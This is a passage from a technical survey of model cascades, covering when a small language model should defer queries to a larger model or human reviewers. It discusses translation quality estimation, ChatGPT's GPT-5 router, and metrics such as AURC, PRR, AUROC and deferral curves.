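If the last query that fits the budget has a gain of 6 points, a fee of 6 points per call would have led to the same choices. The two formulations lead to different choices when the traffic changes. In a week of unusually hard texts, a system with a fixed fee spends more, while a system with a fixed budget stops deferring some queries that it would have deferred the week before. An operator can also set a quality floor and minimise cost, in which case spending rises as far as needed to meet the floor.

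Garland and Berger show how to do both calculations for human review. An operator takes a labelled sample, sorts it by the estimator's score and counts the errors that would remain at each cut-off. Their illustration has ten translated segments, six with errors. Some segments share a score, so a cut-off can only fall at certain points:

| Segments reviewed, worst scores first | Segments with errors left |
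|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 |

With a budget of 30%, reviewers see three of the ten segments and four errors remain. They would have to see eight to leave no more than one error.

Setting a price per review gives different answers from setting a budget. Suppose a missed error counts as 1 and the operator minimises the number of errors left plus the total price of the reviews. The best choice is to review all ten segments at a price of 0.4 per review, eight at 0.55, and only one at 0.6. No price makes three reviews the best choice, although a 30% budget leads to three. The jump from eight to one would be smaller in a larger sample, but in general a budget can produce a review rate that no fixed price would select.

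Garland and Berger assume in both calculations that reviewers correct every error they see, which is optimistic. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in their texts, such as inverted numbers, and the editors found most, but not all, of them.

### Using a quality estimator to call a larger model

Translation services already defer in this way. Moslem and Kelleher describe systems in which an estimator scores a first translation. If the score is too low, the system passes the translation on, sometimes to a language model that edits it rather than starting again.

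In *Translate Smart, not Hard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the translation model Tower-v2. The small model translated test sets for 11 language pairs. The system scored the translations with COMETKiwi and sent the worst-scoring share of each set to the large model. Measured by MetricX, a separate reference metric, the cascade matched the large model's average quality when it deferred 50% to 60% of the texts. Deferring by text length or by the small model's own length-averaged log-probability did about as well as deferring at random.

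Evaluating the cascade with a metric other than COMETKiwi makes it less likely that a good result merely reflects COMETKiwi's quirks. Farinhas and colleagues also asked people to rate translations of 500 English texts into Spanish and Japanese. The ratings showed no significant difference between the cascade and the large model at 30% to 50% deferral, though a sample of this size could miss a small difference. Their formula for computation, which counts parameters and treats outputs as equally long, puts the cascade at about 41% to 61% of the large model's computation at those rates with a 0.5-billion-parameter COMETKiwi, and 55% to 75% with the 10.5-billion-parameter version.

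One reason for the savings is that the large model produced the better translation in only 43% of cases. But the estimator, like a confidence threshold, uses only the small model's output. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a router to predict the gain from using the large model, based on the small model's internal state after it has read the request but before it translates. They used models of 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, translated English to and from Chinese and Russian, and let 30% of requests go to the larger model.

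| How the system picks 30% of requests | Average gain on those requests (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.83 |
| Longest sentences | 9.35 |
| Lowest predicted quality | 11.77 |
| Highest predicted gain | 12.13 |
| Lowest true quality (oracle) | 16.73 |
| Highest true gain (oracle) | 19.48 |

Since only 30% of requests benefit, the gain router raises the average over all translations by about 3.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random choice. With oracle scores, routing by gain beats routing by quality by 2.75 points, which supports the argument for gain. With predicted scores the lead shrinks to 0.36, so in practice prediction accuracy matters far more than the choice between quality and gain.

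### Average quality and rare severe errors

A rule that is best on average can be a poor choice if a few errors cause most of the harm. Suppose an editor has time for ten of 100 translations. Ten are clumsily written marketing leaflets, and editing would raise the quality score of each by 12 points. Another ten are well-written dosage instructions, each with a 10% chance of giving the wrong dose. If a wrong dose lowers the score by 60 points, editing an instruction gains 6 points on average. A rule that maximises average quality therefore sends the editor the leaflets, leaving one wrong dose on average, while a rule that minimises severe errors sends the instructions.

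The instructions would have the better average only if a wrong dose lowered the score by more than 120 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100. An operator could use a scale without a lower limit, or keep this scale and separately cap the rate of severe errors.

The two criteria also conflict in Luo and colleagues' results. They define a severe loss as a case where the large model's translation scores at least 5 points below the small model's. In one case, the small model left the abbreviation "WA" unchanged and the large model wrongly expanded it to Western Australia. The gain router achieved higher average quality than random choice, but severe losses made up 8.19% of the requests it sent to the large model, compared with 7.10% when requests were chosen at random.

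Luo and colleagues then added a check that scores the small model's finished translation before the large model may replace it. Severe losses fell to 5.69% and the average gain rose to 16.73. The true-quality oracle has the same average gain, which suggests that the check relied on human references, so a live system would probably do worse. A check based on predicted quality left severe losses at 8.19%.

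In Metzger's study, three mid-priced language models each translated 15,493 Pali passages. A panel of three stronger models labelled a sample of 3,000 outputs by comparing them with a human translation. Metzger estimates from these labels that 2.9% of all the translations contain a major error, such as a reversed meaning or a missing essential phrase. The panel also scored the sample without seeing the human translation. A person reviewing the worst-scoring 10% would have caught 81.6% of the major errors, and 56.3% of the reviewed translations would have contained one.

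Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations, many of them chosen because they were difficult to judge. In this set, the worst-scoring 10% contained only 47.3% of the major errors. The drop is partly due to the number of major errors in the set, since there were 91 and 50 reviews could have caught at most 55% of them. A fairer comparison is how often a translation with a major error scored worse than one without. This happened about 97% of the time by the panel's labels and 92% by Metzger's. The panel's figure is probably too high, because the same models produced both the scores and the labels.

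Scorers that used less compute did worse. Models of the same class as the translators caught 61.4% of the panel's major errors at the same 10% budget, and a smaller version of COMETKiwi ranked the translations almost at random. The best rule therefore needs three stronger models to score every translation, and the team utility should include that compute as well as the reviewer's time.

### ChatGPT's router

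The router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025 lasted four months for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system" that would save users from having to choose between models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

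On 11 December 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Release Notes* announced that, "to maximize choice", automatic switching would end for free users and subscribers to Go, the $5 plan. These users would get the fast model GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select the reasoning model from a menu. According to The Decoder, summarising a WIRED report, OpenAI also told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. The company said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved.

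The explanation about speed and daily use came from an unnamed source, who said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* offered cost as a third explanation, which was its own interpretation. OpenAI also cited speed when it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2's reasoning model in January 2026, saying in its release notes that users preferred faster responses. Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching, which by March 2026 was an optional setting.

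The router also served a safety purpose by sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which handled them better at the time. Average satisfaction would hardly reflect this benefit. OpenAI defended the removal by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant now did better on safety tests.

If the unnamed source is right, the wait reduced daily use of OpenAI's product more than the better answers increased it. Daily use reflects the company's utility, which may differ from the user's. Someone who returns every day for quick but mediocre answers adds more to the daily count than someone who gives up waiting for an excellent one. None of these accounts compares the quality of the answers with and without the router.

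## How is the quality of deferral measured?

An operator can reduce the small model's errors just by deferring more queries. Comparing two deferral rules at one threshold each can therefore be misleading, so researchers usually compare them over a range of thresholds. The most common measures come from selective prediction, where the model answers only the queries it is likely to get right and leaves the rest unanswered.

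### The risk-coverage curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, a researcher sorts the model's test answers from most to least confident and keeps the top answer, then the top two, and so on. Coverage is the share of queries with a kept answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the kept answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

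Suppose a model gives four answers which are, in falling order of confidence, right, wrong, right and wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with the best ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 100% | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average (AURC) | | 0.333 | 0.208 |

A random ordering has an expected AURC equal to the model's overall error rate, which is 0.5 here.

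AURC mixes the model's accuracy with the quality of the ordering. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that an AURC of 0.05 could come from a perfect ordering of a weak model's answers or a random ordering of the answers of a model with a 5% error rate. Excess AURC subtracts the best achievable value, which leaves 0.125 in the example. Normalised AURC also divides by the gap between random and best:

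$$\frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{best}}} = \frac{0.333 - 0.208}{0.5 - 0.208} = 0.43.$$

On this scale 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance.

Studies of generated text often use the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) defines it as an ordering's improvement over random ordering divided by the best possible ordering's improvement over random. For answers that are either right or wrong, PRR over the whole curve is 1 minus the normalised AURC, or 0.57 here. PRR also works with graded quality scores such as COMET.

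Many researchers compute PRR only up to 50% rejection. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) explains that rejecting more than half of the queries is usually impractical. *ReDAct* (2026), which uses PRR to choose confidence scores for deferral by agents, adds that heavy rejection can inflate the quality figures. The cut-off can change PRR a lot. In the example, averaging only over coverages of 50%, 75% and 100% lowers it from 0.57 to 0.25.

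### Other measures and what they leave out

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three of the four right-wrong pairs in the example are in the correct order, so AUROC is 0.75. A random ordering scores 0.5.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. It counts wrong answers that the system keeps, like AURC, but divides by the number of all queries instead of the number of kept answers. The four values in the example are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. For right-or-wrong answers, AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the model's accuracy a:

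$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

This gives 0.0625 + 0.125 ≈ 0.19. A perfect ordering would give 0.125, so the imperfect ordering adds 0.0625.

Target calibration error measures how closely the actual error rate matches the one an operator asked for. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set a target error rate, such as 10%, and choose the loosest threshold that meets it on calibration questions. They measure the error rate on separate test questions and average the absolute gap between the target and measured rates over targets from 5% to 30%. Because the gap is absolute, error rates of 6% and 14% are penalized equally when the target is 10%, although most operators would be happy with 6%.

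| Measure | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.33 | Whether a good value comes from accuracy or from ordering |
| PRR | 0.57 | How accurate the model is overall |
| AUROC | 0.75 | Overall accuracy, and how serious each error is |
| AUGRC | 0.19 | The error rate among the answers that users actually see |
| Accuracy at 50% coverage | 50% | Every other coverage level |
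| Target calibration error | Needs separate calibration data | How many queries the system answers |

### When the measures disagree

Two orderings of six answers, three right and three wrong, show how far AUROC and AURC can diverge:

| Answers from most to least confident | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
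| Right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The upper ordering has a clearly better AUROC than the lower one, which is worse than chance. But the lower ordering has the better AURC, and the upper one is only about as good as chance by that measure. The metrics disagree because the single confident error at the top of the upper ordering raises its selective risk at every coverage level.

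Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out how much each error counts. If G is the share of answers with equal or lower confidence, an error has weight $-\ln(1-G)$ in a large sample. An error in the middle of the ordering has weight 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has weight 4.6. (The same formula lets developers use AURC as a training loss.)

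On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that one method had higher accuracy and higher AUROC than another but a worse AURC, because of a few very confident errors. Many of the images with such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly have measured mistakes in the dataset. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking on five of the datasets.

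AURC's heavy weighting of high-confidence errors is defensible for a system that answers only its few safest queries, but it suits a cascade less well. If the small model keeps 70% of queries, an error on one of them does the same damage whether the model's confidence was the highest or only just above the threshold.

AUGRC and PRR can also disagree when the model's accuracy changes. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without written reasoning before the answer. On two difficult benchmarks, reasoning improved the AUGRC of confidence scores based on the answer's token probabilities but worsened their PRR. The models made fewer errors, but their scores were worse at identifying the remaining errors. AUGRC is more relevant for choosing between the two complete systems, and PRR is more relevant for choosing a confidence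 score.

A high AUROC does not guarantee that an operator can reach a strict error target either. Phillips and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers spread across different meanings. It had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3-4B on trivia questions. But many answers, both right and wrong, scored exactly zero because all the samples agreed, and no threshold can separate answers with the same score. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, scores of this kind could not bring the error rate below 15% at any useful coverage. When Phillips and colleagues set stricter targets, the actual error rate stayed well above them.

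Results on separate tasks may not carry over to mixed traffic, where one threshold has to serve every kind of query. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) had eight models write commands for outside software. The average log-probability per token had an AUROC of 0.74 on each of two tasks but 0.71 on the two combined, while the total log-probability had 0.76 on each and 0.77 on the two combined. These changes are smaller than the standard errors for a single model. Over all four tasks combined, however, the total had an AUROC of 0.76 and the per-token average 0.71, a gap that averaging the per-task AUROCs would have understated.

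### The deferral curve

None of these measures depends on who receives the deferred queries. That makes sense for abstention, but in a cascade the value of an ordering depends on which errors the expert can correct.

Suppose the model with the four answers can call an expert that is right on three of the four queries. Expert X fails on the second query, where the model is confident and wrong. Expert Y fails on the fourth, where the model is unsure and wrong. The system defers the least confident answers first.

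| Share deferred | Joint accuracy with X | Joint accuracy with Y | Random deferral to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 63% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 69% |
| 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The model, its confidence scores and the expert's accuracy are the same in both cases, so every selective measure has the same value. With X, the cascade performs as well as possible at each deferral rate. With Y, it performs worse than random deferral at deferral rates of 25% and 50%, despite an AUROC of 0.75.

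Each column is a deferral curve, which plots the quality of the pair's output against the share of queries deferred. Rabanser and colleagues summarise the curve as the gain over random deferral divided by the gain that an ideal rule would achieve:

$$s_d = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(\text{acc}_{\text{real}}(r) - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(\text{acc}_{\text{ideal}}(r) - \text{acc}_{\text{random}}(r)\big)\,dr},$$

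where r is the share deferred. A value of 1 matches the ideal rule and 0 is no better than random.

Rabanser and colleagues' ideal rule defers all of the small model's errors first, but it doesn't account for which ones the large model can correct. In the example, it would reach 62.5% accuracy at 25% deferral and 75% at 50%. With straight lines between the points, the ratio is 1.5 for expert X and −0.5 for expert Y. A rule that happens to defer the correctable errors first can exceed the ideal curve, although Rabanser and colleagues describe that curve as an upper bound. To find the true upper bound, a researcher needs both models' answers to every query, and the result is still noisy because answers vary between runs.

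The ratio also does not measure how accurate the pair is. If the small model gets worse, random deferral starts from a lower point, and the ratio can rise while the joint accuracy falls, so it helps to report the small model's own accuracy too, as Rabanser and colleagues do.

The vertical axis can show a graded quality score instead of accuracy. For image captions, Rabanser and colleagues used the probability the language model Gemini assigned to a caption being equivalent to a reference caption. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025), in which the expert can write just part of an output, plots loss against the number of deferred tokens. It reports the area under this curve as a percentage improvement over random deferral. For news summaries, the loss was 1 minus a word-overlap score.

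### Putting cost on the horizontal axis

The share of queries deferred is a poor guide to a cascade's total compute if the confidence score itself takes a lot of compute. Semantic entropy, for example, often uses ten sampled answers. If the small model uses a tenth as much compute per answer as the large one, drawing ten extra samples for each query takes as much compute as calling the large model every time, so the cascade can't save any.

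Studies of routers usually plot quality against average cost. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) reports the area under this curve, the highest accuracy reached, and the quality-neutral cost, which is the lowest relative cost at which the router matches the most accurate single model. *RouteJudge* (2026) divides the area by the width of the cost range to get the average quality over that range.

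That average is fair only if all routers cover the same range of costs. Suppose router A can operate only at costs from 8 to 10 units, where its accuracy rises from 89% to 90%. Router B matches A there and can also run at lower costs, down to 1 unit, where its accuracy is 70%. If straight lines connect these points, A's average is 89.5% and B's is 81.7%, although B can do everything A can. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) avoids this by computing the area for every router over the same cost interval, which starts at the cheapest model for each query.

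### Deciding which answers are right

Plotting any of the curves above requires a label or score for each answer. For free text, researchers usually compare the answer with a reference automatically. A common method is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Its F1 version divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. Researchers often count an answer as wrong if it scores below a fixed threshold, such as 0.3.

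If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it scores 0.29 and counts as wrong. A confidence score that multiplies token probabilities would probably be lower for the full sentence too, and the evaluation would count this as correctly detecting an error, even though the answer is right.

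Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, studied this problem with eight confidence scores, four datasets, four models and seven ways of marking answers. They show mathematically that marking errors unrelated to the confidence score only add noise to AUROC, while errors that correlate with the score systematically favour some methods over others. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the harmless case. If the marking flips each label with probability p, AUROC becomes

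$$\text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p,$$

which is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With 10% of labels flipped, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

Real marking errors are often the harmful kind. In Santilli and colleagues' experiments, answer length alone was a competitive confidence score under word-overlap marking, but it ranked last when a language model marked the answers. Four people also marked each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed with them best, and most older automatic measures agreed poorly.

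*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much the rankings can change with the marking method. It marks the same answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Perplexity ranks answers in the same way as their average log-probability per token. Length-normalised entropy averages a similar quantity over several samples. The bottom three scores in the table use the model's internal activity.

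| Confidence score | AUROC with ROUGE-L | AUROC with judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity from third to fifth. Perplexity's score falls about 31% from its original 0.852. The paper reports the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure. The effect depends on the model: for Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets barely changes, from 0.715 to 0.725.

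A researcher can exploit these differences, deliberately or not. For each of 14 confidence scores, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the marking method that made it look best. Perplexity was among the top three scores in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several judges, and in 44.4% when they chose the method most favourable to it. For answer length, the share rose from 31.2% to 56.2%. The 31.2% suggests that length carries some real information about errors. This agrees with *The Illusion of Progress*, which found that simple length measures can rival semantic entropy, but not with Santilli and colleagues' results, in which length came last when judges marked the answers.

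Language-model judges also make errors. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same model to judge answers and to produce confidence scores could inflate the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the estimated AUROC could have a standard deviation of 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. They recommend computing AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the spread, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. Where possible, Ielanskyi and colleagues prefer tasks with exact checks, such as code with unit tests.

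Marking errors can distort a deferral curve, because the curve depends on how both models' answers are marked. If the small model replies "Canberra" and the large model gives the same answer in a full sentence, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 can mark only the short reply as correct, so deferral appears to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Reporting results that an operator can use

A threshold chosen on the test data will look better than it is. Developers should set it on separate calibration data that resembles the expected traffic, as Phillips and colleagues do, and then report its performance on the test set. Meeting a target on the calibration data does not guarantee meeting it on new queries without further statistical assumptions.

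Results also need confidence intervals. If a system keeps 200 test answers and 5% are wrong, that is only ten errors, and an approximate 95% interval for the error rate runs from 2% to 8%. For areas and AUROCs, researchers can use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the test queries with replacement and recomputes the measure each time. Ye and colleagues did this 1,000 times per model and found typical standard errors of 0.04 to 0.08 on tasks of 200 to 400 requests, so a lead of 0.02 on one such task is weak evidence of a real difference. To compare two deferral rules, it is better to compute the difference between them on each resample, because the same hard queries affect both rules. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimates of AURC are also biased in small samples, although the bias disappears as the sample grows.

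An operator runs a system at one setting, and because two curves can cross, the rule with the larger area may be worse at the chosen deferral rate. If a cascade will defer 30% of queries, the most useful figures are its quality, total cost and rate of severe errors at 30%, compared with those of a plain confidence threshold at the same cost. *RouterArena* (2025) shows why the setting matters. Most of the routers it tested operated close to the cost and accuracy of their strongest model, while two, vLLM-SR and CARROT, cut costs by about 35% and lost less than 2% in accuracy.

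## When is a confidence threshold enough?

A confidence threshold works well if the small model's score separates its right answers from its wrong ones and the expert does better on the queries with low scores. For generated text, developers can choose among several scores.

### Confidence scores for text

The sequence log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. Token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. If the candidates for the next token have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, the entropy in bits is

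$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if two tokens have half each. Averaging it over the answer's tokens gives a score for the whole answer.

Other scores compare several sampled answers. Agreement uses only the share of the largest group of equivalent answers, while semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to the shares of all the groups. In an example from *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026), a small model answers the same four-option question with D, A, B, D and C. The agreement is 2/5, or 0.4. The group shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.92 bits, the highest value possible with five samples and four options. If all five answers were identical, the semantic entropy would be 0.

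A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. This needs only one call, and it works with paid interfaces that hide token probabilities. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, notes that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities and that OpenAI turns them off for reasoning models. But many models give high confidence whether or not their answers are right. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

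### The length problem

The sum of the tokens' log probabilities, like the product of their probabilities, penalizes long answers. The sum is −0.53 for five tokens at probability 0.9 and −1.01 for fifty tokens at 0.98, so a threshold on it defers the long answer first, even though the model assigned a higher probability to every token in that answer. Averaging the log probabilities gives −0.11 and −0.02, so the short answer is deferred first.

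*Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging can overcorrect for length. Thresholds on the sum of token log-probabilities tended to defer long outputs regardless of quality, while thresholds on the average tended to defer short ones.

An average can also hide one doubtful token among many predictable ones. Suppose 49 tokens of a fifty-token answer have probability 0.999 and one, a person's name, has 0.3. If the question asked for the name, only the 0.3 matters, but the average log-probability is −0.025, which makes the answer look much safer than the five-token answer above.

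The lowest token probability would expose the name, but it brings back the length problem, because a long answer has more chances to include an unlikely token. A low probability can also reflect a harmless choice between two synonyms. Gupta and colleagues therefore used quantiles, sorting an answer's token log-probabilities from lowest to highest and taking the value a given fraction of the way up the list. The 0 quantile is the minimum and the 0.5 quantile is the median. Quantiles often beat the sum and the average, but the best quantile differed between datasets.

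One solution is to train a small rule to combine several quantiles. In tests with FLAN-T5, a family of models with up to 11 billion parameters, this rule was the most consistent of the methods compared across classification, question answering, reading comprehension and translation. Adding internal representations from the small model and from the large model's middle layers improved it further, though using the large model's representations requires running part of that model before deciding whether to use it.

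A fixed quantile may be enough in some systems. Wang and colleagues compared six ways to combine token scores on language understanding and translation tasks, using a small model they had trained specifically for use in a cascade. The 0.4 quantile did about as well as the average they usually used.

### When a threshold matches the best rule

Even a perfect estimate of the small model's chance of being right, $p_M$, may not be enough to decide when to defer, because the best rule defers when the expert's chance of being right, $p_E$, exceeds $p_M$ by more than the fee. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on $p_M$ gives the same deferral curve as this rule if both rank the queries in the same order, which means that the expert's lead, $p_E - p_M$, must shrink as $p_M$ rises.

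A confidence threshold is optimal if the expert is equally reliable on every query. It can also be optimal if both models do worse on the same queries. For example, if the model is right with probability $p_M$ and the expert with probability $0.5 + 0.5\,p_M$, the expert's lead is $0.5\,(1 - p_M)$. This lead shrinks steadily as $p_M$ rises, so a threshold is still optimal.

A confidence threshold can defer the wrong queries when ranking them by confidence differs from ranking them by the expert's lead, which is how much more likely the expert is to answer correctly. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that each wrong decision adds an expected loss equal to the gap between that lead and the fee for deferring. Mistakes on queries where the lead is close to the fee therefore add almost no loss, which helps explain why thresholds are hard to beat.

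They describe three situations where a threshold can do badly, and tested each with image classifiers:

- **A specialised expert.** The larger network had trained on all the dog photographs in the ImageNet collection but only 2% or 4% of the other photographs. A threshold sent it doubtful images of all kinds, including many that it was bad at. A rule that took account of the expert's strengths deferred mainly dogs and was more accurate. When the larger network had trained on everything, such a rule gained little.
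- **Noisy labels.** Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Neither network could predict these labels, so the small one had low confidence and the threshold wasted calls on images where the large one did no better.
- **Distribution shift.** Some classes had 500 training images and others had 50, but all were equally common in the test. The larger network coped better with the rare classes, and the small network's confidence was a poor guide to where that advantage lay.

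### Estimating the expert's success

A deferral rule has to decide whether calling the large model is worthwhile before the operator pays for the call. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to predict the large model's advantage from the small model's output probabilities. In the simplest version, the target is 1 if only the large model is right, −1 if only the small model is right, and 0 otherwise. Other versions predict either the large model's top probability or the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct label. Training any of the three requires both models' outputs on labelled examples, but neither model has to change.

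If the large model's errors are unpredictable, the best prediction of its success is the same for every query, so the learned rule becomes a confidence threshold and has no advantage. A learned rule can also overfit. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and even a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on the training data but poorly on the test data.

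*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* uses more information. A model with 86 million parameters estimates from the question how likely the large model is to answer correctly. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, then uses this estimate and the probabilities that the small model's internal layers give each possible answer. The experiments paired the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 on five sets of questions with fixed answer choices.

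| Area under the deferral curve | Plain threshold | Small model's internal layers | Internal layers and estimate of large model's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.871 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| MMLU | 0.541 | 0.544 | 0.554 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.503 | 0.519 | 0.517 |

Estimating the large model's success helped on three datasets and slightly hurt on two. The full method matched the accuracy of a plain threshold at 20% deferral while deferring only 9% to 18% of queries, which cut total cost by 6% to 29%. The largest saving was 42.5% on BoolQ, compared with a plain threshold at 40% deferral. Since the estimate lowered the overall score on that dataset, most of the saving probably came from better information about the small model.

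Phillips and colleagues also improved the estimate of whether the small model will succeed. They trained a simple classifier, or correctness probe, to predict from the model's internal activity on a question whether it would answer correctly. On trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.888 for Qwen3-4B, against 0.844 for semantic entropy. For Ministral 8B, semantic entropy did better, with 0.823 against the probe's 0.750. Combining the two scores usually worked better than semantic entropy alone, including at strict error targets. However, training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

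### Thresholds in practice

Burleigh tested stated confidence on 2,100 decisions about whether a high-school student had met a marking criterion in a conversation with a maths chatbot. Three experts labelled each decision, and the majority label counted as correct. In each of three model pairs, the small model gave its judgement and then the probability, from 0 to 100, that the judgement was right. Burleigh measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 when agreement is perfect.

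| Model pair | Small model's kappa | Large model's kappa | Cascade's kappa | Share deferred | Cost saving over large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% | 81% |

For each pair, Burleigh looked for the cheapest threshold with a kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold came that close for the Gemini pair. Flash-Lite's stated confidence took only three different values, nearly all close to 100%, so a threshold could do little to separate its answers.

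The Claude cascade saved 76%, but Haiku alone would have saved 83%. The cascade gave up those seven points to close about half of the small gap in kappa between Haiku and Opus. The cascade's kappa was 0.017 below that of Opus, with a 95% interval from 0.039 below to 0.005 above, so the test can't rule out a loss larger than Burleigh allowed.

The test also shows a mild form of the problem with noisy labels. The experts disagreed on 213 decisions, and Haiku's average confidence was 83% on these and 91% on the rest. A threshold therefore tends to send disputed cases to Opus, but a stronger model can do little to resolve disagreement among experts. On the 139 decisions that the cascade deferred, kappa rose from 0.211 with Haiku to only 0.471 with Opus.

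Token entropy did far worse in Mudgal's tests of models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Across seven model pairs and five benchmarks, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 cases, for both right and wrong answers. The models usually gave short answers, such as a single letter, with a probability above 0.999 for each token. Mudgal then sampled five answers per question and sent questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model. This method was the most accurate of seven approaches in 13 of the 35 cases, while the small model's single answer was the most accurate in 11.

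The largest gains came from pairing SmolLM2-360M with the much stronger Phi-3.5-mini, which raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 15% to 65%. None of the seven approaches sends every question to the larger model, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from choosing the right questions. Each case also had only 20 to 50 questions. Semantic entropy failed completely for Gemma3-1B, which repeated the same wrong answers, so there was no signal to defer. Where it worked, it typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer.

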